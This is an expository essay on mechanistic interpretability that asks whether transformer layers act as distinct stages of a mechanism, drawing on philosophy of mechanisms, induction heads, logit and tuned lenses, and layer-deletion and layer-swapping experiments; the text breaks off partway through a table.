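# Are Transformer Layers Stages of a Mechanism? Sequential Processing and Computation Spread Across the Residual Stream

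## What a stage of a mechanism is, and what a transformer layer does

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers that share one design but differ in their learned weights. A large model has dozens of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96), and they always run in order from the bottom of the stack to the top.

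Because the layers run in a fixed order, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks, often divide them into groups and assign each group a function. For example, early layers might recognise the words, middle layers look up facts about them, and later layers choose an answer. On this view the groups are stages of a mechanism, like the steps of digestion. Several findings count against this view. A transformer's prediction often sharpens gradually over many layers. Experimenters can delete a layer, or swap two neighbours, with surprisingly little loss in performance. Neurons in several layers sometimes compute a single feature together without using one another's results, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. The question matters in practice because some methods for editing what a model knows, or for monitoring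 it, target particular layers on the assumption that a particular process happens there.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stage", which can have a very weak meaning or a quite demanding one. Philosophers of science have worked out the demanding sense in some detail.

### Mechanisms and their stages

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes from start ...". Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do to produce change, such as binding or unwinding. In nerve transmission, one neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap to the next neuron and bind to receptors there, changing that cell's voltage. In DNA replication, the double helix unwinds and exposes slightly charged bases. Complementary bases then bond to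 these, and after several more stages there are two helices.

A good description of a mechanism has to get the timing right, because the activities must have "a temporal order, rate, and duration". It also has to show what Machamer and colleagues call productive continuity. In a mechanism written as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity by which one thing produces the next, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the explanation has a gap. Listing A, B and C in the right order is therefore not enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) counts mere temporal sequences among the things that are not mechanisms. In DNA replication, for example, the helix must unwind before complementary bases can bond, because the bonding needs the open strands that unwinding produces. A stage in this sense is a step that does its own operation and passes a product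 to the next step.

Machamer and colleagues did not insist on sharp boundaries between stages. Their most detailed example is the sodium channel, a protein that lets sodium into a nerve cell. A spreading change in voltage pushes on positive charges in the protein, part of the protein rotates and opens a pore, a hairpin-shaped section moves into the pore and makes it selective for sodium, and sodium ions flow in. They number these steps one to four but say the steps are "more accurately viewed as continuous processes". So a smooth change from layer to layer does not, on its own, refute the idea that a transformer has stages, because a process can run continuously while some parts depend on the results of others.

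In *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, Bechtel (2011) made a more serious criticism of the start-to-finish wording, arguing that it leaves out the cycles on which living things depend. One of his examples is Thunberg's attempt in 1920 to describe the breakdown of certain acids in the cell as a chain, from succinic acid through several intermediates to acetic acid. Thunberg could not extend the chain, because removing two more hydrogen atoms from acetic acid would give no known compound. He therefore proposed a loop, in which two molecules of acetic acid join to make succinic acid again. He had the details wrong, and in 1937 Krebs and Johnson replaced them with the citric acid cycle, but they kept the loop. In a loop no stage comes first, and a part's behavior can depend on operations that seem to be downstream of it. Machamer and colleagues did allow that stages may form "forks, joins,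 or cycles", but Bechtel complains that they did nothing with the remark.

In *Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel argues that sequential accounts are a valuable first approach. He thinks biologists could spot departures from sequence only once they had a sequential account to compare them with. But he also suspects that people fall into linear accounts by habit, picturing one part that finishes its job and passes the result along. The same habit may shape how people understand transformers, since the standard diagram shows a stack of boxes.

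An aggregate, as the philosopher William Wimsatt uses the term, is the opposite extreme from an ordered mechanism. Its parts are interchangeable, their arrangement doesn't matter, and the whole is a simple sum. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the mass of a sandpile, which does not depend on where the grains lie, with a mantle clock, which stops if someone rearranges the gears. Real systems fall anywhere between the two extremes, and much of the argument over transformer layers is about how close they are to being an aggregate.

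### What one layer computes

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, and interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector for the token, usually combined with information about its position. Each layer then adds to it twice. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h_i = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\left(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

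$$x_i^{(\ell)} = h_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h_i)$$

The stream after a layer equals the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, starts from the same equations. These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vectors between steps.

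Attention moves information between positions. An attention head applies three linear maps to the stream, which give a query, a key and a value at every position. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A mask blocks later positions, so information flows only forwards through the text. A layer usually has many heads, which run in parallel and add their results. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

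After the last layer, $L$, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. These two steps are called the readout.

The usual way of talking about all this comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, researchers at Anthropic who took apart very small transformers. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it and "writes" by adding a vector back. The words suggest a clerk with a notebook, but the operations are matrix multiplication and addition. Since every layer adds and none replaces, the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

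$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{attention\ output}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP\ output}_\ell\right)$$

Unlike a station on an assembly line, a layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. Layer 30 can read what layer 3 wrote whether or not the 26 layers between them acted on it, so if layer 3 does produce an intermediate result, the step that uses it need not be layer 4. Elhage and colleagues express this with "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, which measures how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Information also stays in the stream until some layer cancels it, and two heads that write into separate subspaces (separate sets of directions) need not interact.

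The residual stream has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own, however. Halfway up a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count a hundred neurons in the layers below for every dimension of the stream. Yang and colleagues can avoid this crowding in the networks they build by hand, where each layer writes to components of the stream that were empty before, as a simple program assigns each variable once. A trained network has to let the contents of its stream overlap, which is one reason it is hard to tell which layers read which information.

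### Three meanings of "layers are stages"

People who describe layers as stages may be making any of three claims, and only one of them needs an experiment.

The mildest claim is that the computer runs the layers in order. This is true by construction, because layer 10 takes as its input the stream that layer 9 outputs.

A slightly richer claim is that later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Within a single run of the network this is also true by construction, but it settles less than it seems to. It gives a partial order, which means that it rules out influence in one direction and leaves open whether there is any influence in the other. Let $x$ stand for the streams at all positions, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ stand for everything that two successive layers add. After both layers the streams are

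$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\left(x + f_1(x)\right)$$

If the upper layer reads none of the directions that the lower one writes, $f_2(x + f_1(x))$ is just $f_2(x)$, and the two layers could have run in parallel. If the lower layer also reads nothing that the upper one writes, they could have run in the opposite order. The difference $f_2(x + f_1(x)) - f_2(x)$ is the lower layer's effect on the upper layer's output, and serial dependency means that this difference matters to the result. Yang and colleagues prove that two unrelated transformers (without normalisation) can be combined into one by giving each its own part of a wider stream, and they note that it makes no difference which one's layers go on top. The combined network has a definite sequence of layers, but neither transformer's layers depend on the other's.

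The stronger claim is that each layer, or each band of neighbouring layers, performs its own operation and passes on a product that later layers need. This is what Machamer and colleagues meant by "stage". The equations don't guarantee such a division of labour, because they give every layer the same form. Whether training has given the layers different jobs is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models, or between tasks within one model.

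Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the vocabulary of Machamer and colleagues to an image-recognition network. The set-up conditions are the parameters and the input image, the intermediate activities are the transformations in successive layers, and the termination condition is the final set of class probabilities. This description would fit any feed-forward network, including one whose layers all did much the same thing. Rabiza also observes that lower layers respond to edges and curves and higher ones to more complex shapes, which is better evidence that layers are distinct stages. But that finding is about image networks, and extending it to language models would need separate evidence.

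### Depth is not quite time

Depth gives a transformer's operations an order but no rate or duration, although Machamer and colleagues ask for both. In a biological mechanism, rate and duration affect the result. The daily clocks that Bechtel describes rely on a protein that blocks the transcription of its own gene until the cell has broken the protein down, and the length of the day they keep depends on how long that takes. A transformer, by contrast, gives the same output on a chip half as fast. When people say that a model "takes ten layers" to resolve an ambiguous word, they are counting positions in a sequence, and some of those layers may have contributed nothing to resolving the word.

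There is also a second time axis. A language model produces text one token at a time: it runs the whole stack, picks a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Within one run, influence goes only up the stack, so Bechtel's point about cycles has little purchase there. Across runs it has plenty. What layer 40 computed for one token can change which token comes out, and that token is then input to layer 1. (Some designs also send the stream through the same layers several times within a run, which puts a loop inside the stack itself.)

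Layer order limits what a head can read from earlier positions. A head in layer 10 takes its keys and values from other positions as they stood after layer 9. It cannot use the results of layer 40 at an earlier position, even if the computer finished that work long before, except through their effect on the token that the model emitted.

### Induction heads: two steps that must come in order

The induction head is the best small example of layers that work as stages. Its task is to continue a repeated pattern, so if B followed A earlier in the text, the model should predict B when A appears again. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define this task exactly in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For each position, the model must output the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none.

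Take the sequence C A B D A. The right continuation is B, since B followed the earlier A. Two attention heads in different layers can predict it together. At every position, the head in the lower layer attends to the previous position and copies the token there into the residual stream as a label. The head in the upper layer uses the current token as its query, the labels as its keys and the tokens as its values.

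| Position | Token | Label that the first head writes | Match with the query "A" at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | (none) | no |
| 2 | A | C | no |
| 3 | B | A | yes |
| 4 | D | B | no |
| 5 | A | D | no |

The match is at position 3. The upper head copies the token there, B, and the readout turns it into the prediction. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) adds that the lower head copies the previous token in a remapped form, so that "the previous token is A" does not get confused with "this token is A".

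Without the lower layer, the key at position 3 can carry only what position 3 had at the start, which is that its token is B and that it is third. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty as B and the second A having no information in common at the start. A single head can match A with A, but that match falls on position 2, and copying from position 2 gives A. The head cannot attend one place to the right of the match either, because finding the match already takes its only step.

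Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models instead learn rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and the current token is that one, make a third token more likely". These rules reflect patterns in the language and sometimes lead to wrong predictions. A head that learns to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" will also raise the odds of "keep … in bay". The two-layer mechanism does not depend on these patterns, and it works even on repeated strings of random tokens.

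Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can solve the task if it is big enough, but the number of heads times the vector size times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

Their proof relies on the same missing label. In it, Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants one of them, whose position only he knows. They interleave Alice's bits with markers from Bob, all of them 0 except for a "?" just before the bit he wants, and put a final "?" at the end. The correct continuation of this sequence is Bob's bit. In a one-layer model, the contribution of each of Alice's bits to the final position cannot depend on the marker beside it, so Alice can compute her part without knowing which bit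 Bob wants and send him a summary for each head. If a small one-layer model could do the task, these summaries would let Bob recover any bit from a message shorter than the string itself, which is impossible. The argument does not apply to a two-layer model, because the first layer can combine each bit with the marker beside it.

More layers do not seem necessary, even for harder versions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers also suffice when the prediction depends on the last several tokens, not just one.

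Trained networks use this mechanism. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer model without MLPs and could read the steps from its weights. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches on what the first retrieved, and the output matrix passes on what the second retrieved. The researchers then proved that training a simplified version can change only 19 independent numbers. Three of these grew large, one for each step, and when they froze the other 16, the induction head still formed, and slightly faster.

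Interventions give similar but less clean results. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measuring how much of the damage from knocking out the head this repaired. It repaired 99% for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head, plus another 10% once he allowed for longer matches. The idealised patterns therefore account for almost all of the first step and about three-quarters of the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output while holding the second layer's attention and values fixed. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer contributes to the answer almost entirely through the second. Earlier in training it also contributed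 directly.

All this is good evidence for stages, but the stages are heads rather than layers. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, most heads took no substantial part in such composition, and those of them in the upper layer worked roughly like extra heads in a one-layer model. One layer can contain a head that depends on the layer below and several that do not. In a deeper model, the two heads of an induction circuit need not be in adjacent layers, as long as one writes the label before the other does the matching.

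### Four tests

None of these works includes a checklist for deciding when a layer, or a band of layers, counts as a stage. The four tests below are one interpretation of Machamer and colleagues' definition, and someone with a looser idea of mechanism could reasonably drop one or two.

One test of whether layers are stages of a mechanism is whether their order matters. If a researcher can shuffle the layers, or run two of them on the same input, and the output hardly changes, those layers are more like grains in a sandpile than parts of a clock. Order clearly matters for the induction head, since a matching head at the bottom would have no labels to match. But sensitivity to order is fairly weak evidence that layers are stages, because training fits each layer to the kind of input it normally gets. A misplaced layer may fail because its input has an unfamiliar scale, rather than because it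 lacks something a particular earlier layer produces. A small change in the output is ambiguous too, since a second head that does the same job can hide the loss of the first.

Productive continuity requires an intermediate product that later layers use, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. Researchers can often train a small classifier to extract some fact from the stream at a given depth, but this shows only that the fact is decodable, not that any later layer uses it. Showing use requires removing or altering the product and checking whether the later operation changes as the account predicts. The experiment that cut the first layer's direct path to the output is a good example, because it separated that layer's direct effect from its effect through the next layer.

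A layer may not count as a separate stage if its operation isn't distinctive. Suppose that twenty layers each move the same estimate a little closer to the right answer, which is known as iterative refinement. Each layer may build on the one before, so order could matter and every layer could have a product. But all twenty would perform the same activity, so it would be more natural to count them as a single stage.

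One test of whether a layer is a stage of a mechanism is whether its operation stays at the same depth across inputs. Machamer and colleagues want mechanisms to work "always or for the most part in the same way", but they do not require each step to have a fixed location, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mechanisms need not be localizable at all. Failing this test therefore undermines only the claim that a given layer is a stage of the mechanism, not the claim that the mechanism exists. The first claim matters to anyone who wants to intervene at a chosen layer. A model might have a sequence of steps that begins at layer 12 for one prompt and at layer 20 for another, and an edit or a monitor at layer 15 would then catch it partway through in the first case and before it had started in the second.

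## Reading the model's prediction after every layer

The idea that successive layers improve a single estimate comes from research on image recognition. Researchers there had begun to train residual networks, whose layers add to a running vector as a transformer's do. Many assumed that each layer computed a new level of representation from the one below, such as shapes from edges. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, called this the representation view. They proposed instead that a group of neighbouring layers works on one representation, which the first layer estimates roughly and the others refine.

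Suppose a network has to convert weeks into hours. On the representation view, an input of two weeks might give 14 (days) after one layer and 336 (hours) after the next. Anyone who stopped the network early would get the right answer to a different question. A refining network holds an estimate of the hours throughout, so stopping early gives a rough answer to the right question:

| After layer | Estimate for two weeks | Estimate for one week | Errors |
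|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 204 | −36, +36 |
| 2 | 330 | 174 | −6, +6 |
| 3 | 336 | 168 | 0, 0 |

If $a^k$ is the estimate after layer $k$ of the group, and $A$ is the value it is heading for, Greff and colleagues require that

$$\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0$$

so the errors average out to zero over many inputs, as they do in each row of the table. They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network with four groups of layers. The average error was close to zero in three groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer within each group. In the last group the estimates ran too low. This is fairly weak support, because a running sum of random numbers that average zero would behave similarly. It too gets closer to its own end point, on average, with every step.

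Greff and colleagues kept the idea of stages but applied it to whole groups of layers, with a new level of representation beginning wherever the network changes the dimensions of its vector. They also conceded that layers within a group might come to depend on a particular order. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so if the layers form groups, the architecture doesn't show where one ends and the next begins.

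### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In a language model, the natural candidate for the estimate is the prediction of the next token. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced a cheap way of reading it in 2020, the logit lens. A model normally applies its final normalisation and readout once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies them to the stream after any layer $\ell$:

$$P^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(\ell)})\right)$$

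Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $P^{(\ell)}$ is a full set of next-token probabilities. After the last layer, these are the model's actual output, and after any earlier layer, they are what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, the kind of pattern that induction heads continue. The lens might show C entering the 20 most likely tokens at layer 6, then rising in rank until it is first at the last layer.

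The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For two other models, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. It was also systematically biased toward some tokens. The bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo, whereas the final outputs of a small and a very large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

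They traced the trouble to two causes. Later layers add vectors whose average is not zero, so leaving them out hands the readout a stream unlike any it normally gets. And the directions that carry a given piece of information drift with depth, so the readout, which suits the last layer, misreads the earlier ones. Their tuned lens corrects for both by giving each layer a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

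$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell)$$

The vector makes up for the missing average, and the matrix translates the directions. Training adjusts only these and keeps the model fixed. The lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution, rather than the token that actually came next, so that training doesn't push it to learn things the model hasn't.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens puts the correct next token first in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens:

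| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Curves like these are the main evidence that transformers refine a prediction step by step. Belrose and colleagues added a more direct test on a larger model, Pythia 6.9B. They compared the vector that each layer adds with the gradient of the loss, which is the direction that makes the prediction worse fastest. At every layer, the added vector pointed partly against the gradient at least 95% of the time, as expected if each layer improves the prediction a little. But the cosine between the two vectors never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but it means that at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could be preparation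 for later layers or could do nothing useful, and this measurement doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Phases and blocks

More recent work with these lenses has mostly found patterns in how predictions gradually improve. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) describes a pattern of guessing and then refining. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones, and later layers change roughly 80% of those early predictions. Determiners such as "the" become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When an answer has three tokens, the first emerges at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, presumably because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New" does for "York".

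Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight models from two families. For each layer, they found the directions in the stream where the lens makes its largest corrections and measured how similar these were to the next layer's directions. The similarity rises over roughly the first 20% of the stack, stays nearly flat for the next 59%, and falls over the last 21%.

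They interpret the three parts as phases. In the opening phase, layers add candidate tokens, and the stream spreads over more and more directions. The share of positions where the trained lens ranks the model's eventual choice first rises from 20% to 35%, compared with only about 1% for the logit lens. During the long middle phase, one candidate pulls ahead, and the trained lens reaches about 56%. The closing layers then write that candidate in a form the readout can use, with additions up to ten times as large as earlier ones. The size of these additions is surprising because Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) reported in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that the last layers often barely change the stream.

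The evidence does not yet establish that these phases are stages of a mechanism. The procedure places one breakpoint in each half of the stack, so it will always return three phases. A simple rise, plateau and fall fits the similarity curves well, but the accuracy of the lens changes smoothly across both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues also made no interventions, as they acknowledge, so nothing yet shows that the middle layers depend on what the opening layers produce.

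A study of tabular foundation models reached a similarly mixed result. These transformers take a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined six of them and concluded that their layers make small, incremental improvements. The distance between rows of different classes generally grows with depth, and a small model that runs one layer repeatedly does almost as well as one with six separate layers.

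In four of the six models, though, the layers fell into blocks, and the vectors changed little within a block but sharply between blocks. When the researchers gave every layer its own trained decoder, performance rose abruptly at certain layers rather than steadily. Classifiers trained on an early layer also worked better on later layers than the other way round, which suggests that later layers keep the old information and add new information that pure refinement would not predict. Rezaei Balef and colleagues describe four overlapping stages and call iterative refinement and specialised circuits "non-competing" hypotheses. Greff and colleagues had proposed something similar, with refinement inside a group of layers and a change of operation between groups.

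### Does gradual improvement rule out stages?

Even if the lens shows the prediction improving a little at a time, that is only weak evidence that no layer does a distinct job.

A lens detects only information that already bears on the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stream in an early layer may hold information about position in directions that the unembedding ignores. With an induction head in a random sequence, the label that the lower layer writes at the final position doesn't help to predict the next token, so even a perfect tuned lens would find nothing there. It would find the right answer after the upper layer, so the two steps would look like one jump. In a large model with thousands of such mechanisms, the preparatory steps would stay invisible and their results would arrive gradually, which would look like refinement.

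A defender of the refinement view can answer that the tuned lens recovers far more than the logit lens, and that what it recovers matters to the model. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream that most affect the tuned lens's prediction, then erased each one inside the model by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89), which is good evidence that the lens isn't just picking up noise. But erasing directions that barely affect the lens still changed the model's output somewhat, so the lens misses part of what later layers use.

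The tuned lens may also overstate what the model has computed by a given layer. Because it is trained to match the final output, it compensates for what later layers will do, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes. Its training could also explain its early "guesses" of frequent tokens, since a lens that could extract nothing from the residual stream would do best by predicting common words. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses that updated on the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the predictions at early layers. This makes a simple training bias an unlikely explanation, though it does not show that the model itself uses anything like a guess at that depth.

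A lens also doesn't show whether later layers use what it reads. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank high. The best evidence on this question comes from Gupta and colleagues. They had seen with the tuned lens that on multiple-choice questions the valid options (A, B, C and D) rise to the top in the first half of the model, and that the later layers choose among them. They then ran an experiment without a lens, in which they took the stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one, and the switch came at about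 the depth the lens had indicated.

So the readings do track something real, but in this case it looks more like two stages than steady refinement. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the later layers choose from what the earlier ones collected, because a late insertion may carry over a finished answer as well as a set of options.

Averaging over prompts can also hide abrupt changes. If ten prompts switch from the wrong answer to the right one at ten successive layers, one prompt per layer, average accuracy rises by a steady 10 percentage points per layer, although no single prompt improves gradually. The smooth table from *Darkness Visible* hides similar differences between prompts. In the same model, "Lincoln" takes first place after "Abraham" at layer 1, "moon" overtakes "planet" at layer 11, and "second" reaches first place only at layer 12 on a prompt about the speed of light.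 The tuned lens ranks the correct token first at some layer for 47% of positions, but only 39% are correct at the end, so at least 8% of positions had the correct token in first place and then lost it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found similar instability in models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Their tuned-lens answers flipped back and forth between layers before settling, and flipped more when the image was noisy.

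Some averages also change abruptly. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) ran tuned lenses on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They found that the probability of the chosen answer rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. The logit lens gives that word a probability near zero for the first 22 of 28 layers. When the model avoids the word, its probability rises in the last few layers and then falls again. When the model uses the word, the probability keeps rising, reaching 0.86 in the cases where the context most strongly favored the word.

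The refinement view is compatible with sudden jumps in a lens reading, because probabilities and rankings exaggerate small changes. Suppose the right token's score starts 4 points below that of its only rival and gains one point on it per layer. Its probability rises from 2% to 98% over eight layers, but nearly half of that rise happens in the two middle layers, as the gap moves from −1 to +1. A ranking exaggerates even more, since it changes at a single layer. Likewise, an average can change smoothly even if the underlying steps are sudden.

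Intervening on the steps is a better test, and *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) did so. It found that after a model's top token stops changing, its second choice settles, then its third, in order of rank. The researchers could tell from the residual stream which token the model was settling, and by altering the stream they could move it from settling the first to settling the second. This is evidence of discrete steps within what looks like one long refinement. However, the depth at which the top token settles varies widely between prompts, so these steps do not belong to particular layers.

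## Removing and swapping layers

Deleting a layer, or running it in the wrong place, and seeing what happens to the output tests the layer more directly than reading the stream with a lens. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a network of 54 residual blocks to classify small photographs, then removed one block at a time without retraining. Removing most blocks barely changed the error rate, while removing one of the few that reduce the image's resolution raised it modestly. They also trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance.

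### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explained the difference by counting routes through the network. A residual block computes

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

so a signal can either pass through $f_i$ or go around it. Two options at each of $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. With four blocks there are 16:

| Blocks on the path | Which blocks | Paths | Paths left after deleting block 2 |
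|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1-2; 1-3; 1-4; 2-3; 2-4; 3-4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1-2-3; 1-2-4; 1-3-4; 2-3-4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1-2-3-4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 8 |

Deleting any one block leaves half of the paths intact, and short paths are the most likely to survive. VGG has only one path, shown in the bottom row, so a single deletion breaks it.

The same counting suggests that swapping two neighbouring blocks should do less harm than deleting one of them. Swapping blocks 2 and 3 changes only the four paths that use both (2-3, 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 1-2-3-4) and leaves the other 12 unchanged.

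Veit and colleagues found that error rose gradually as they removed more blocks. Removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about a thousandth of the paths, yet the error rate was still only about 20%. Error also rose gradually as they shuffled more blocks. They compared the network to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of many models, so that losing a few has little effect.

The path count has limits as an explanation. It treats the paths as separate contributions that add up, but the blocks are nonlinear, so $f_3(a+b)$ is generally not $f_3(a)+f_3(b)$. Deleting any block removes half of the paths, so the count also can't explain why some blocks matter more than others. And a network can keep half of its paths while losing a particular mechanism completely. For example, if the two heads of an induction circuit sit in blocks 1 and 3, every path that carries the mechanism passes through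 both blocks, so deleting block 1 removes all of those paths.

### Deleting and swapping in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. To delete a layer, they set everything it adds to the residual stream to zero. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran the upper one first. They compared the altered models, without retraining them, with the originals on a million tokens of varied text.

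The altered models kept 72–95% of the original top predictions. One layer is only about 3% of a 32-layer model, and losing it changed a larger share of predictions than that. But a strict chain of stages would have failed outright, as VGG did. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting them, as the path count predicts. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some neighbouring layers commute, meaning that their order makes little difference.

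Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly made the same predictions as before.

### Four proposed stages

This difference between the ends and the middle led Lad and colleagues to propose that language models work in four stages. They supported the proposal with measurements on other model families (Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5).

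They call the first stage detokenization, because it undoes the splitting of text into tokens. Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens in the early layers and becomes less local with depth. Some early heads also seem to assemble words from their pieces. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 attends from the last piece of a word such as "circumnavigate" back to the earlier pieces, most strongly to the first. It does not do this for tokens that don't form a word.

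The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds representations of meaning. Lad and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The logit lens's next-token predictions were still very uncertain at those depths, so the word's meaning was decodable well before the prediction had settled.

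From about the midpoint, the lens's prediction becomes steadily more definite. Prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, also become common from this point. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling because the neurons seem to work as a group. In GPT-2 XL, classifiers that combined several neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any single neuron did, and sometimes better than the model's top choice.

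Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model. In the last few layers, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber them, and the MLPs add larger vectors to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening. As further evidence for it, they report that running a block of late layers twice made the final prediction more concentrated.

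The proposal fits these measurements, but most of them show only that something changes with depth. Productive continuity requires the kind of evidence that comes from disrupting the features from the second stage and checking whether the third then fails, which Lad and colleagues did not do. Swapping neighbouring layers doesn't test the order of the stages either, because two neighbours usually belong to the same stage. Lad and colleagues also concede that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that the model may process individual tokens differently from the average.

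Their best evidence that the stages differ in kind comes from comparing MLP outputs before and after adjacent layers are swapped. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they took each MLP that a swap had moved one place earlier and compared its output with its own usual output and with the usual output of the MLP it had displaced. In the second stage, the output was closer to that of the displaced MLP. Iterative refinement predicts this, since each layer would make whatever update the estimate still needed. In the third stage, a moved MLP's output stayed much the same and had little in common with its neighbours' outputs, so those MLPs look more like specialised parts.

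### Rearranging the whole middle

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. They left some layers at each end alone and tried six treatments of the layers in between. From least to most harmful, these were:

| Treatment of the middle layers | How it works |
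|---|---|
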